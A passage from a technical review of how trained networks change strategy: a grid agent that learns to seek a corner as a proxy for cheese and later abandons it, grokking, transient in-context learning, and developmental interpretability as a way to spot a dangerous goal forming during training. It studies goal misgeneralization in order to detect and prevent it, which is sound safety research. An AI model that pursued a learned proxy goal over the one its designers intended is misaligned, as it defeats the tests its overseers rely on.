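and this formula was never wrong by more than 9.1%. It gives about step 600 for α = 0.4 and γ = 0.97, step 990 for the displayed run's settings, and step 1,600 for α = 0.4 and γ = 0.99. Someone with a few finished runs could therefore have forecast the start of corner-seeking in a new run without looking at any of its checkpoints. The team fitted no such formula to the second switch, which is the one a designer would most want to predict.

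These dates also depend on how closely a checkpoint must match a policy to count as following it. The team set the limit at 15% of the maximum possible distance between the checkpoint's action probabilities and the policy's. Stricter limits lengthened the median interval between the first two policies by up to 43%.

When γ is closer to 1, delay reduces the mouse's reward less, so there is less pressure on it to take a direct path. A drifting mouse in the left-hand column, ten cells below the corner, takes about 20 steps to get there because half its moves run into the wall. At γ = 0.97 it earns 0.57 on average, compared with 0.76 for a direct path. At γ = 0.99 the figures are 0.83 and 0.91.

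### How complex a policy is

Elliott and colleagues explain the order of the policies with *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that relates learning to the shape of the loss around a solution. Its measure of complexity is the *local learning coefficient*, written λ. Around a trained network's weights is a region of nearby settings whose regret is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. When λ is larger, the policy depends on more of the weights having the right values, so fewer changes to them leave it almost as good.

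If regret grows with the square of one weight's distance from its best value, the range of acceptable values is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. Each additional weight that affects regret in the same way, independently of the others, adds another 1/2 to λ, while weights that don't affect regret add nothing.

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so the team estimated it. Starting from a checkpoint, they ran training steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the starting weights, and recorded the average rise in regret. With their settings, the estimate is 1,000 times that rise. Over 25 seeds, the mean estimate was 28.42 while the mouse drifted, 126.17 while it sought the corner and 328.69 while it sought the cheese. By the counting rule above, these values correspond to models with about 57, 252 and 657 independent weights, though a single layer of the real network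 has more than 65,000 weights.

The spread was wide, with standard deviations of 5.65, 47.04 and 85.21. The pattern is also open to doubt because regret has a maximum. A bad policy therefore has less room to get worse when its weights change, so the estimate of λ might partly reflect regret. The team tested whether λ was a linear function of regret across the three policies and, over 23 runs, rejected this (p ≈ 0.0001). The total size of the weights, a cruder measure, rose steadily through training and showed no steps.

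During the last stage, the estimate fell slowly while the policy and its regret hardly changed. The network was apparently finding simpler ways to produce the same behaviour. Two checkpoints that act identically may therefore differ internally, and the earlier one may be more complicated.

### When a better policy is worth its complexity

The theory describes an idealised learner that never settles on a single network. It starts with some belief in every possible setting of the weights, and after n episodes it has multiplied its belief in each setting by e^(−nG), where G is that setting's regret. The total belief in a policy depends on its regret and on how many settings produce it almost equally well. After n episodes, only settings within about 1/n of the policy's best regret still count, and their volume is about (1/n)^λ. The total is therefore about e^(−nG) · n^(−λ). Taking the logarithm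 and reversing the sign gives the *free energy*,

F = nG + λ log n.

The learner favours the policy with the lowest F. The complexity penalty in F grows slowly with the amount of data, whereas the description-length penalty in Marty and colleagues' formula is fixed.

Let δG be the regret saved by moving to a better policy and δλ the complexity added. The learner switches at the point n* where the saving equals the charge:

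n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

Moving from drifting to seeking the corner adds δλ = 126.17 − 28.42 = 97.75. If the saving were 0.05, the right-hand side would be 1,955, and n* would be about 19,300.

| Episodes (n) | Regret saved, n·δG | Charge for complexity, δλ·log n | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 833 | Drift up and left |
| 10,000 | 500 | 900 | Drift up and left |
| 19,300 | 965 | 965 | Tie |
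| 40,000 | 2,000 | 1,036 | Seek the corner |

The idealised learner's belief depends exponentially on F, so it shifts quickly from one policy to the other once n passes n*. A proxy can likewise persist while data are limited, because the learner favours the simple corner-seeker even though the cheese-seeker earns more.

### The formula against the runs

Elliott and colleagues predicted from this theory that regret would fall in sudden drops between plateaus and that λ would rise at each drop. Their runs matched both of these qualitative predictions, but the formula's numerical predictions were much less accurate.

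The saving of 0.05 was only an illustration. Based on the rewards in the first table, the real saving is 0.14 for the first switch and 0.37 for the second, which puts the switching points at about 6,100 and 4,600 episodes. But a single training step uses 9,600 episodes, and the mouse started to seek the corner near step 990, after some 9.5 million episodes. This mismatch doesn't refute the explanation, because Elliott and colleagues don't specify how the idealised n relates to the number of episodes in real training, and a suitable conversion could account for the difference.

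No such conversion would correct the order of the switching points. The second comes before the first, so with these coefficients the corner-seeker never has the lowest free energy, and the learner should go directly from drifting to seeking the cheese. Yet 23 of 25 runs learned to seek the corner before they learned to seek the cheese. The conflict would disappear if the corner-seeker's coefficient were below about 110 instead of 126. The team notes that estimates of this type are probably biased, so the measurement may be wrong.

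The first switch came later as α increased, by about 69 steps for each increase of 0.1. This is also awkward to explain, because a higher α puts the cheese in random cells more often, which penalizes continued drifting more and should make the switch come sooner.

The theorems concern the idealised learner, and Elliott and colleagues say its relation to gradient descent is an open problem. For a suboptimal policy such as the corner-seeker, the free-energy formula also requires a condition on the variance of the regret estimates, which they did not verify. The evidence comes from an open grid with deterministic moves. The theory gives a reason to expect a simple proxy to come first and give way later, but nobody can yet use it to predict the timing.

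### Signs that the corner would not last

The most useful sign at step 2,000 was the level of regret. It had been flat at 0.37 for a long time, and the designer of such a simple grid knows that zero is possible. When α = 0.6, a perfect corner-seeker misses the cheese in 42.5% of training levels. As in the image studies, the errors that the proxy still made created the pressure to abandon it. In most real tasks nobody knows the best possible reward, so a plateau is harder to interpret.

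The coefficient λ would have been less help, because it rose when the policy changed and Elliott and colleagues report no rise beforehand. Estimating it for one checkpoint also took longer than training an entire run, about five hours on a graphics processor compared with about three on a slightly older one.

In a more promising side experiment, they estimated λ again using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where the corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker both behave perfectly and no test of behaviour could distinguish them. The second switch still often appeared as a spike or a sudden change of slope. Such measurements might reveal a change of goal even to someone who had never thought of moving the cheese, which would avoid the main weakness of conflict tests. However, these estimates varied much more, both within and between runs, and they too marked the change only when it happened.

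Another possible sign is how often the agent already does the right thing by chance. Training by reward can strengthen only moves that the agent makes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests this with an agent that solves text puzzles by choosing tools. The usual tool for an obstacle, such as a key for a chest, normally works 80% of the time, but in a changed world only the alternative works. A failed attempt looks the same in either world. Before training, the study used the starting model to calculate the expected number of groups of attempts with at least one success using the alternative. Across 400 runs, this number predicted whether the agent learned to switch.

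The corresponding quantity in the grid is the probability that a corner-seeking mouse still moves right or down. A mouse that never did so would never find cheese in those directions, so training on more random levels could not correct it. Two checkpoints with the same conflict score could therefore develop differently if only one still explored a little. Nobody has tested this in the cheese grid, but a test would require only the action probabilities, which are easy to record.

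### Rough drafts or different policies

Elliott and colleagues contrast two views of early policies. On what they call the standard view, training refines and adds to an early policy, and a suboptimal result comes from imperfect optimisation or too little compute. On the view they draw from singular learning theory, an early policy can be different in kind from the later one, and the agent can switch to a different underlying method. An agent may then fail to reach the best policy because a simpler one offers a better trade-off between performance and complexity for the amount of data it has had.

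A designer can correct an early policy and expect the correction to carry over if training only refines that policy, but early tests may reveal little about the final policy if training replaces the early one.

The mouse's behaviour is not enough to tell whether training replaced the early policy or added to it. The mouse's apparent goal changed quickly, but the corner-seeker already took a shortest path to the cheese in every corner level and in 29% of the random ones, and the cheese-seeker does the same in those levels. The final policy could therefore be the earlier one with moves to the right and down added. The runs in which the mouse learned to go down before it learned to go right look very much like additions to an existing policy. The best evidence for a deeper change is the spikes in λ on corner-only levels, where something in the network changed even though the behaviour did not,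 but the spikes are too noisy to be strong evidence. Deciding between the two views would require finding out how the network represents the corner and the cheese before and after the switch.

In other mazes, early goals did persist. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them further on a second object. They then put each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of their first goal, even those the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature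 more, and the second goal's other feature much less, than they would have without the overlap. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

The two results are compatible because the training pressures differed. The second-stage mazes in this comparison contained only the new goal, so an agent lost no reward by keeping its preference for the old one. In the cheese grid, training discouraged going to the corner on every random level where doing so made the mouse miss the cheese. An early goal seems to last when later training doesn't discourage it, as with the near-perfect shortcuts in image classifiers.

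Brown and Young also offer a way to forecast the outcome without a checkpoint or a full pilot run. They represent an agent by a few numbers for how much it values each feature, and simulate how training would change those numbers. They fitted the simulation to agents they had already trained, and it accurately predicted the preferences produced by other training sequences, including types of sequence not used in the fitting. Like Marty and colleagues' method, it needs a list of candidate features beforehand.

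### How rare the exceptions can be

In the runs where the mouse stopped heading for the corner, at least 40% of the training levels had the cheese in a random cell. Elliott and colleagues simplified a maze from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who tried much smaller shares of such levels, from 10% down to 1 in 100,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used mazes with inner walls and tested the finished agents on levels where the cheese could be anywhere.

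With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, the mouse kept seeking the corner until α reached about 10%. Below that, it reliably reached the corner wherever the cheese was, so this was goal misgeneralization rather than a failure to navigate. The change with α was gradual. Agents trained with more random levels found the cheese across more of the maze, but even fairly robust agents failed to collect it in particular cells. A single average over conflict levels would hide these failures.

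The threshold depends on the proxy. In a second task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the mouse could learn to go to the dish instead. Separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough to prevent this failure. In a third task, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests and could learn to hoard keys, and the threshold was again about 10%. Langosco and colleagues had earlier studied CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level, and found that moving the coin in only 2% of levels greatly improved the results. But in their maze, which had the cheese in the top-right corner, letting the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner didn't stop the agent from relying on the location unless that region was quite large.

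How easily the network can detect the proxy also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had drawn the dish on six layers of the mouse's input and the cheese on only one. When they drew both on one layer, all the training methods became fairly robust even at small α. The levels and rewards were the same in both versions, so the extra layers made the dish easier to detect without making it more predictive.

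The free-energy formula roughly explains why rare exceptions have so little effect. A corner-seeker's regret is proportional to α, because it loses reward only in the random levels. Reducing α from 0.6 to 0.01 in the open grid cuts its regret from 0.37 to 0.006. If the coefficients stayed the same, the agent would need about 90 times as many episodes to switch to seeking the cheese.

This suggests that some entrenched proxies would disappear with more training, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found evidence of this in the dish task. When the cheese and dish were apart in 0.1% of levels, the mouse was still going to the dish after 200 million moves, the length of their normal runs, but it gradually stopped when they continued training. When the cheese and dish were apart in even fewer levels, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion moves than most of the methods described next did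 after 200 million. Whether a proxy counts as entrenched or temporary depends partly on when the designer stops training, and the early checkpoint could look the same in both cases.

### Training on the levels that go worst

A designer can also change which levels the mouse trains on. Rare failures hardly lower a corner-seeker's average reward, but it may lose nearly all the reward on each level where it fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents on levels with high regret. In the ideal version, an adversary always chooses the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the agent tries to minimize that maximum regret.

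They proved that this rules out the failure in principle. Some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of zero has an average regret of at most ε on any level the adversary could have chosen. The same bound holds for any mixture of those levels, including one in which the cheese is never in the corner. The bound does not depend on the share α. The adversary also needs no information about the proxy, because any proxy that reduces reward in some level produces regret there.

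Practical methods only approximate this. One keeps a store of 4,096 levels, samples new ones from the usual mixture, estimates the regret on each and retains those with the highest regret. A more advanced method also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse. In the corner task, every version of these methods was robust when 1% of levels had the cheese placed at random, while ordinary training needed 10%. Given exact regrets, the editing method was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested. When edits could also move the cheese, the method succeeded even at α = 0 because it could create the missing levels.

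The choice of regret as the target matters, because training on the levels with the lowest reward failed badly. The store filled up with levels in which walls cut off the cheese, about 80% of the total for most mixtures. No policy can earn any reward in such a level, so the agent learned nothing from it. The best possible reward there is zero, so the regret is also zero and a regret-based method discards the level.

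The weak point is estimating regret, because calculating it exactly requires knowing the best possible reward for a level. The team could calculate that reward for their mazes, but *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that this is intractable in complex environments, so practical methods use substitutes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret as the highest reward the agent had ever obtained in a level minus its recent average there. With this estimate, an agent that has never done well in a level appears to have little regret there. This happened in the keys and chests task, where the agent was unlikely to do well in the conflict levels by chance. The editing method did worse than ordinary training in that task when it used this estimate.

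*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) raises a related objection, that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are sparse and then correspond poorly to the agent's success rate. Both studies instead use *learnability*, which prioritizes levels that the agent solves some of the time. That may suit driving, but it could be a poor way to expose a proxy. A mouse that always goes to the corner never solves a level with the cheese at the bottom right, so that level would get no priority, even though the mouse needs to train on such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues observe that nobody had yet studied whether learnability methods prevent this kind of failure.

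## Transformers that change strategy late in training

When the mouse changed goals, it was unclear whether training had replaced the old policy or built on it, because nobody had examined the network's internals. Researchers have examined the internals of several small *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, that also change strategy during training. A transformer processes its input as a row of positions, and its *attention heads* move information between them. On some tasks these networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. On others they first work out the rule from the examples in their input, then switch to memorised answers. A designer who relied on an early checkpoint would wrongly expect the final model to memorise in the first case and to work out the rule in the second.

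### Memorising first, adding later

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is known as *grokking*.

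The memorised answers were a proxy for addition, and the pairs left out of training served as a conflict test. A designer who ran that test at epoch 5,000 would have seen that the network could not yet add and would probably have predicted that it never would, but it learned to add later in training.

The finished network adds by rotation, much as people add hours on a clock face. It represents a number a by the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed frequency. It then combines the angles of the two inputs and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

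cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The score is highest for the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right one. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score 1.40. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

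Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. Their *restricted loss* measures the loss with only the five frequencies kept in the output, so it falls as the circuit improves. Their *excluded loss* measures the loss on the training pairs with those five frequencies removed. Memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies and depend little on these five, so the excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

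| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorisation | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400: circuit formation | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000: cleanup | Flat | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit therefore developed over 8,000 epochs in which neither the ordinary training loss nor the ordinary test loss changed. Test results did not improve during that time because the memorised solution was still contributing to the output. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a later study of related tasks, describes this contribution as noise that masks the general algorithm.

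In the image classifiers and the cheese grid, the proxy's remaining errors drove the change. Memorisation made no errors on the training pairs, so the change came instead from *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The Fourier circuit gives the same answers as memorisation on those pairs, but with smaller weights. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared.

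### What the progress measures needed

Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the finished network. A designer at epoch 5,000 would not have known which of the 56 possible frequencies to keep, so could not have calculated either measure. The team also measured how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones. A designer who only suspected that frequencies mattered could have calculated this, but the concentration rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping.

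Computing the sum of the squared weights requires no theory of the circuit. The sum fell smoothly during circuit formation, so it would have shown that the network was still changing, but not what it was changing into.

Even someone who expects a Fourier circuit has to choose a progress measure that suits the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that progress shows up as concentration on a few frequencies in addition, but as an imbalance between sine and cosine components in multiplication.

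None of these measures showed when the switch would happen, and Nanda and colleagues stated that they could not predict it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) addresses the timing by treating the Fourier solution as a region of small weights that regularised training contracts towards. It presents this account of how long the switch takes as a complement to a 2023 proposal by Varma and colleagues about which solution wins. They argued that the general circuit wins because it produces larger output scores for the same size of weights.

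### Reading the prompt, then recalling the answer

The opposite switch occurs with *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied it in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Each training prompt contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third image for the network to label. One of the first two images always showed the same character as the third, so the network could copy that image's label. The dataset had 12,800 characters, with 20 images of each. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorize the labels.

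The team's conflict test swapped the two labels in the prompt. If X had label 24 in training and Y had 25, the test paired X with 25 and Y with 24, then asked for X's label. A network answers 25 if it uses the labels in the prompt and 24 if it relies on memory.

The network first learned to answer from the prompt. Between about 3 million and 20 million training prompts, it used both the prompt and memory, and relied increasingly on memory. By the end of training, it gave the remembered label every time. A designer who wanted a model that learns from its prompt would have had one at an early checkpoint, but further training would have removed that behaviour.

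The final strategy, however, combined recall with use of the prompt. The network remembered the right label but chose only among the labels in the prompt, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. When the right label was missing from the prompt, the network did barely better than chance. When the label was there but next to the wrong image, accuracy was 98.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. A designer who had considered only "reads the prompt" and "recalls the label" might have tested for recall by removing the label. The network would have failed, and the designer might have concluded that it still read the prompt.

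### One half of the network changes its job

Singh and colleagues traced both strategies through the network. At first, heads in the first layer copied information about each image to the label that followed it. Second-layer heads, called *induction heads*, then attended to the label whose image matched the query and copied it to the output. Later, the first-layer heads attended to their own positions instead. The second-layer heads still copied a label from the prompt, but now selected the one paired with the query's character during training.

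The team confirmed this by combining parts of different checkpoints. Giving earlier checkpoints the finished network's second layer hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very start of training. Freezing the first layer at a given checkpoint kept the network's strategy roughly as it was at that point, even when the other weights came from later checkpoints.

This change falls between refinement and complete replacement, because half of the network kept its function while the network's answers on the conflict test reversed. A designer who found working induction heads both early and late in training might well assume that the strategy had stayed the same, so finding one part of a circuit is not enough to identify the strategy.

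The two strategies also helped each other. When the team changed the labels from prompt to prompt, so only reading the prompt could work, a new network got stuck and learned very slowly. It learned quickly when given the second layer of the finished network from the main experiment. A stricter test used second layers from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy. Layers saved between about 10 million and 32 million prompts into training helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Prompt reading therefore emerges partly because the network is already building components for the strategy that will replace it.

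A small mathematical model reproduces this combination of help and competition. Let L₁ be the error of the prompt-reading circuit and L₂ the error of the hybrid circuit. The training loss is

(L₁ + μ) · L₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖².

Here only the first circuit uses the list of numbers a, only the second uses the list d, and the bars denote each list's size. Both circuits also depend on two shared lists, so progress on one circuit can help the other. They compete because the last term penalises having both a and d. Once the prompt-reading circuit is perfect, L₁ is zero, but a loss of μL₂ remains, and only the hybrid can remove it. In the simulation, μ was 0.1 and d was eight times as long as a, which made the hybrid slower to learn. Prompt reading appeared quickly and later faded.

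If μ is zero, a perfect prompt reader cannot improve further, and the model predicts that the faster strategy will last. Singh and colleagues tested this by changing the training data so that the prompt contained the exact image the network had to label, rather than a different drawing of the same character. This made matching easier, and prompt reading persisted. In a 12-layer transformer it showed no sign of declining by the end of the run, though the switch is much slower in larger models anyway.

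### A trade-off that shifts during training

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, explain a similar switch without invoking shared components. Each prompt came from a task, defined by eight hidden numbers that determined how an output depended on eight inputs, apart from some noise. The transformer saw up to 16 examples and had to predict each output. The team trained transformers on different numbers of tasks, from 1 to 32,768, and on an unlimited supply.

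A network can memorise the training tasks and work out which one fits the examples, or it can use *ridge regression*, a standard method that fits any task but pulls its estimates towards zero. In a simplified case, suppose each task is a single slope, training used only the slopes 1 and −1, and the noise has the study's variance of 0.125. Given one example with x = 1 and y = 0.6, a memorising network estimates the slope as almost exactly 1, while ridge regression gives 0.6/(1 + 0.125) = 0.53. If the true slope is 0.5, ridge regression is close, but the memorising network will still give an estimate close to 1 however many examples it sees.

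With very few training tasks, the transformers went straight to memorising. With 16 to 128 tasks, their error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as they memorised. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there. With 182 or 256, they ended up in between. Early tests on new tasks would therefore have shown improvement with both 128 and 362 tasks, though the two networks finished with different strategies.

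Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free-energy formula, in which accuracy matters more, relative to complexity, as data accumulates. Memorising always gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but each extra task makes memorising more complex and reduces this advantage. With a moderate number of tasks, the network therefore learns the simpler method first and memorises later, when there is enough data for the lower loss to outweigh the added complexity. They estimated complexity with the local learning coefficient. Among networks that finished by memorising, the estimate rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary generalisation began. Above 32 tasks it levelled off, which the theory did not predict. They suggest that these networks may not have memorised completely.

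In both accounts, the model switches late because the later strategy still has a lower training loss, so the early strategy should last longer if that advantage shrinks. Singh and colleagues removed the advantage by repeating the query image in the prompt, and Carroll and colleagues reduced it by adding tasks.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the early strategy appears because it is simpler, while Singh and colleagues argue that it must also be quick to learn and lie close to the path towards the final strategy. The experiment with changing labels favours adding this second explanation, at least for their task. If only loss and complexity mattered, removing the rival strategy should have favoured prompt reading, yet the network learned it more slowly. Singh and colleagues also have stronger evidence about mechanism, because they intervened on the network's layers, while Carroll and colleagues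 compared measurements of finished networks. Carroll and colleagues' account is more general, but they acknowledge that their main formula does not cover grokking, where the later solution is simpler and the training loss is about the same.

### Forecasting the switch from the number of tasks

Carroll and colleagues did not use their formula to give dates. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, fitted a similar one to real training runs. They treated a transformer's prediction as a weighted average of a memorising rule and a generalising rule. After N training steps on D tasks, the weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

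η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − C(D).

ΔL is how much lower the memorising rule's loss is on the training tasks, and C is its additional complexity penalty. The team estimated complexity by compressing a program for each rule together with any data it stores, much like the description length used for the coloured digits. Fitting the formula to real networks gives three numbers: γ sets the overall scale, α accounts for training extracting less from each further example, and β, within C, sets how heavily complexity counts.

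Suppose α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.02 and C = 4. The weight on memorising is 12% after 10,000 steps, 50% after 40,000 and 88% after 90,000. The halfway point is

N* = [C/(γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

The exponent here is 2, so halving the memorising rule's advantage in loss delays the switch from 40,000 steps to 160,000. As the number of tasks D grows, the advantage shrinks and the cost rises, so the delay can grow much faster than D.

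The team tested the formula on three tasks: regression, labelling and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. They tried 72 combinations of settings, with 11 training runs for each. In regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. In all three tasks, the calculated weight on memorising had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the networks' measured closeness to the memorising rule.

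These scores are impressive for a formula with only three fitted numbers, but the forecast was easier than the one a designer needs. The team fitted the formula on 80% of a grid of combinations of number of tasks and training time, then tested it on the other 20%. A designer with a single run in progress has no such grid. The formula also doesn't apply at the start of training, before a mixture of the two rules describes the network well.

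The formula's fit depended partly on adjustments and training details. In three settings the compressed programs gave the wrong complexity, so the team multiplied the size of the generalising program by five. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped moving towards memorisation sooner than the formula predicted. Lowering the learning rate during training helped, but in one regression experiment this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

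Transformers with wider internal layers also memorised more, and their fitted complexity penalty was smaller. A small pilot model might therefore still generalise at a point where the full-sized model had already begun to memorise.

### A map with four strategies

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a task with four candidate strategies. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current one. A network could predict the next state from how often each state had appeared in the sequence so far (overall frequencies), or from what had followed earlier appearances of the current state (transitions). It could also use either kind of evidence to identify which training chain had produced the sequence, then recall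 that chain's probabilities.

| Number of training chains | Order in which the strategies appear |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Frequencies; recall using frequencies; recall using transitions |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Frequencies; transitions; recall using transitions |
| Above about 7,000 | Frequencies; transitions |

A checkpoint from the first stage looks much the same whatever comes next, so the number of chains is a better predictor than the checkpoint. Close to a boundary, even the number of chains isn't enough to predict what a model will learn. When Gibson and colleagues trained models with 64 different seeds on 94 chains from the same distribution, some soon learned to use transitions and others had not done so after 50,000 steps, with few in between.

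They explain the lower boundary as a race between memorising and forming a circuit that uses transitions. The circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising slows down as chains are added. When the team slowed the learning of the transition circuit, without changing what the network could compute, the boundary roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising, the boundary rose tenfold.

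The upper boundary seems to be a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. Below it, the transition strategy's duration grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. Compared with 1,000 chains, the strategy should therefore last about four times as long with 4,000 and 36 times as long with 6,000. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000.

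Researchers still disagree about whether generalisation ever becomes permanent. Carroll and colleagues observed that networks trained on enough tasks never left ridge regression. Under their theory, these networks eventually should, and the researchers could not explain the discrepancy. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that some of these networks are still gradually switching to memorising. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, the networks were still moving closer to memorising, relative to generalising, after 100,000 steps. The storage limit that Gibson and colleagues propose would stop this shift permanently. No finite training run can rule out a later switch, so a finding that a network is "still generalising" applies only to the training length tested.

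### The list of candidate strategies

All these methods rely on knowledge that a designer may not have while a run is in progress.

| Study | What it tracks or forecasts | Strategies to name beforehand | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Growth of a hidden circuit | Addition by rotation, with its exact frequencies | The finished network |
| Carroll and colleagues | Paths of networks trained on different numbers of tasks | None to find the main directions of change, two to interpret them | A family of finished runs |
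| Wurgaft and colleagues | Weight on memorising at a given step | Two, as exact formulas | The loss and complexity of each, and runs for fitting |
| Gibson and colleagues | Order of strategies by number of chains | Four, as exact formulas | Runs with many different numbers of chains |

The researchers could list the possible strategies because they had designed the tasks and knew exactly how the data was generated. Nobody can make such a list for the text that trains a large language model. Even in a two-layer network, Singh and colleagues found a final strategy that earlier work had not listed. If the true strategy is missing from the list, a forecast that divides the model's behaviour among the listed ones will still produce percentages that may look reasonable.

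Carroll and colleagues come closest to working without a list. They recorded the predictions of all their networks throughout training and calculated the main directions in which those predictions varied. The second direction corresponded to the difference between memorising and ridge regression, although the calculation didn't use the formula for either. The first two directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, and the team needed the formulas to recognise what the second direction represented. Still, a developer with several finished pilots could use this method to detect the pilots' behaviour converging and later separating, then look for the cause.

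### What a flat loss leaves open

The loss at which training plateaus can rule out some strategies. In the Markov-chain experiments, the training loss flattened near the loss of a known strategy. A network whose loss matches that of predicting from overall frequencies cannot be making full use of transitions, because its loss would then be lower. A matching loss is much weaker evidence that the network is using a particular strategy. In modular addition, both memorised answers and the Fourier circuit gave almost no training loss. Different circuits can even produce the same predictions. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network without induction heads that normally recalled stored chains. With enough chains and internal capacity, it learned to predict from transitions in new ones.

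A plateau is also poor evidence that learning has stopped. In another simplified transformer, Gibson and colleagues tracked the two kinds of attention that form the transition circuit, attention to the previous state and attention to matching states. Both grew steadily from the start of the plateau, but the loss barely changed until they were large, then dropped abruptly. For training by plain gradient descent on the final prediction only, the theory predicts a wait before the drop proportional to N/log N, where N is now the length of the sequence. Lengthening sequences from 256 to 1,024 states should make the wait about 3.2 times as long. Experiments supported this relationship, but it did not hold for more sophisticated optimizers and ways of encoding position.

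Comparing the loss plateau with the lowest possible loss was the most useful warning in the cheese grid, and it would also expose a transformer that predicts from frequencies when transitions would do better. In modular addition, this comparison would have been falsely reassuring because the training loss was already close to its minimum. A designer who sees a flat loss should therefore also plot the size of the weights and repeat the conflict tests at later checkpoints, including tests the model has already passed.

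## Open language models examined from first step to last

*Developmental interpretability* is the study of how a network's internal structure forms over training. It is partly an attempt to avoid needing a list of candidate strategies, as the forecasts for small transformers did. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed the approach in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, by analogy with developmental biology, which explains an organism by following its growth from an embryo. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in phase changes that researchers could understand the finished network by studying one change at a time. They hoped to detect when the structure changes and which weights are involved, so that other tests could focus on those times and weights. At best, they hoped, developers could prevent a dangerous goal from forming,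 or stop the training run when one appeared.

With an instrument that only detects a change, a developer would know when to repeat the conflict tests. If the instrument also identified the new feature, the developer would know which conflict test to write. If it measured how much the output relied on that feature, it could replace part of the test.

### Models with a published history

The research needs models whose developers publish checkpoints from the whole run. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and all trained on the same text in the same order. The second generation of OLMo, a family from the research institute AI2, trained on about 4 trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words), compared with about 300 billion for Pythia. MultiBERTs is a collection of retrained copies of BERT, a *masked language model*, which learns by filling in hidden words in a sentence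 instead of predicting the next word.

Studying early changes in a model requires early checkpoints, however long the training run. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found a large reorganisation near step 1,000 in Pythia. They could not check for it in the OLMo releases they examined because these had no checkpoints early enough.

### A grammar pattern that appears abruptly

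*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first detailed histories of this kind. The team trained BERT models with three seeds and followed an attention pattern that tracks grammar. For example, when the model has to fill in "nests" after "builds ugly", one attention head may attend to the adjective and another to the verb. They scored the pattern by how often attention picked out a word's correct grammatical partner.

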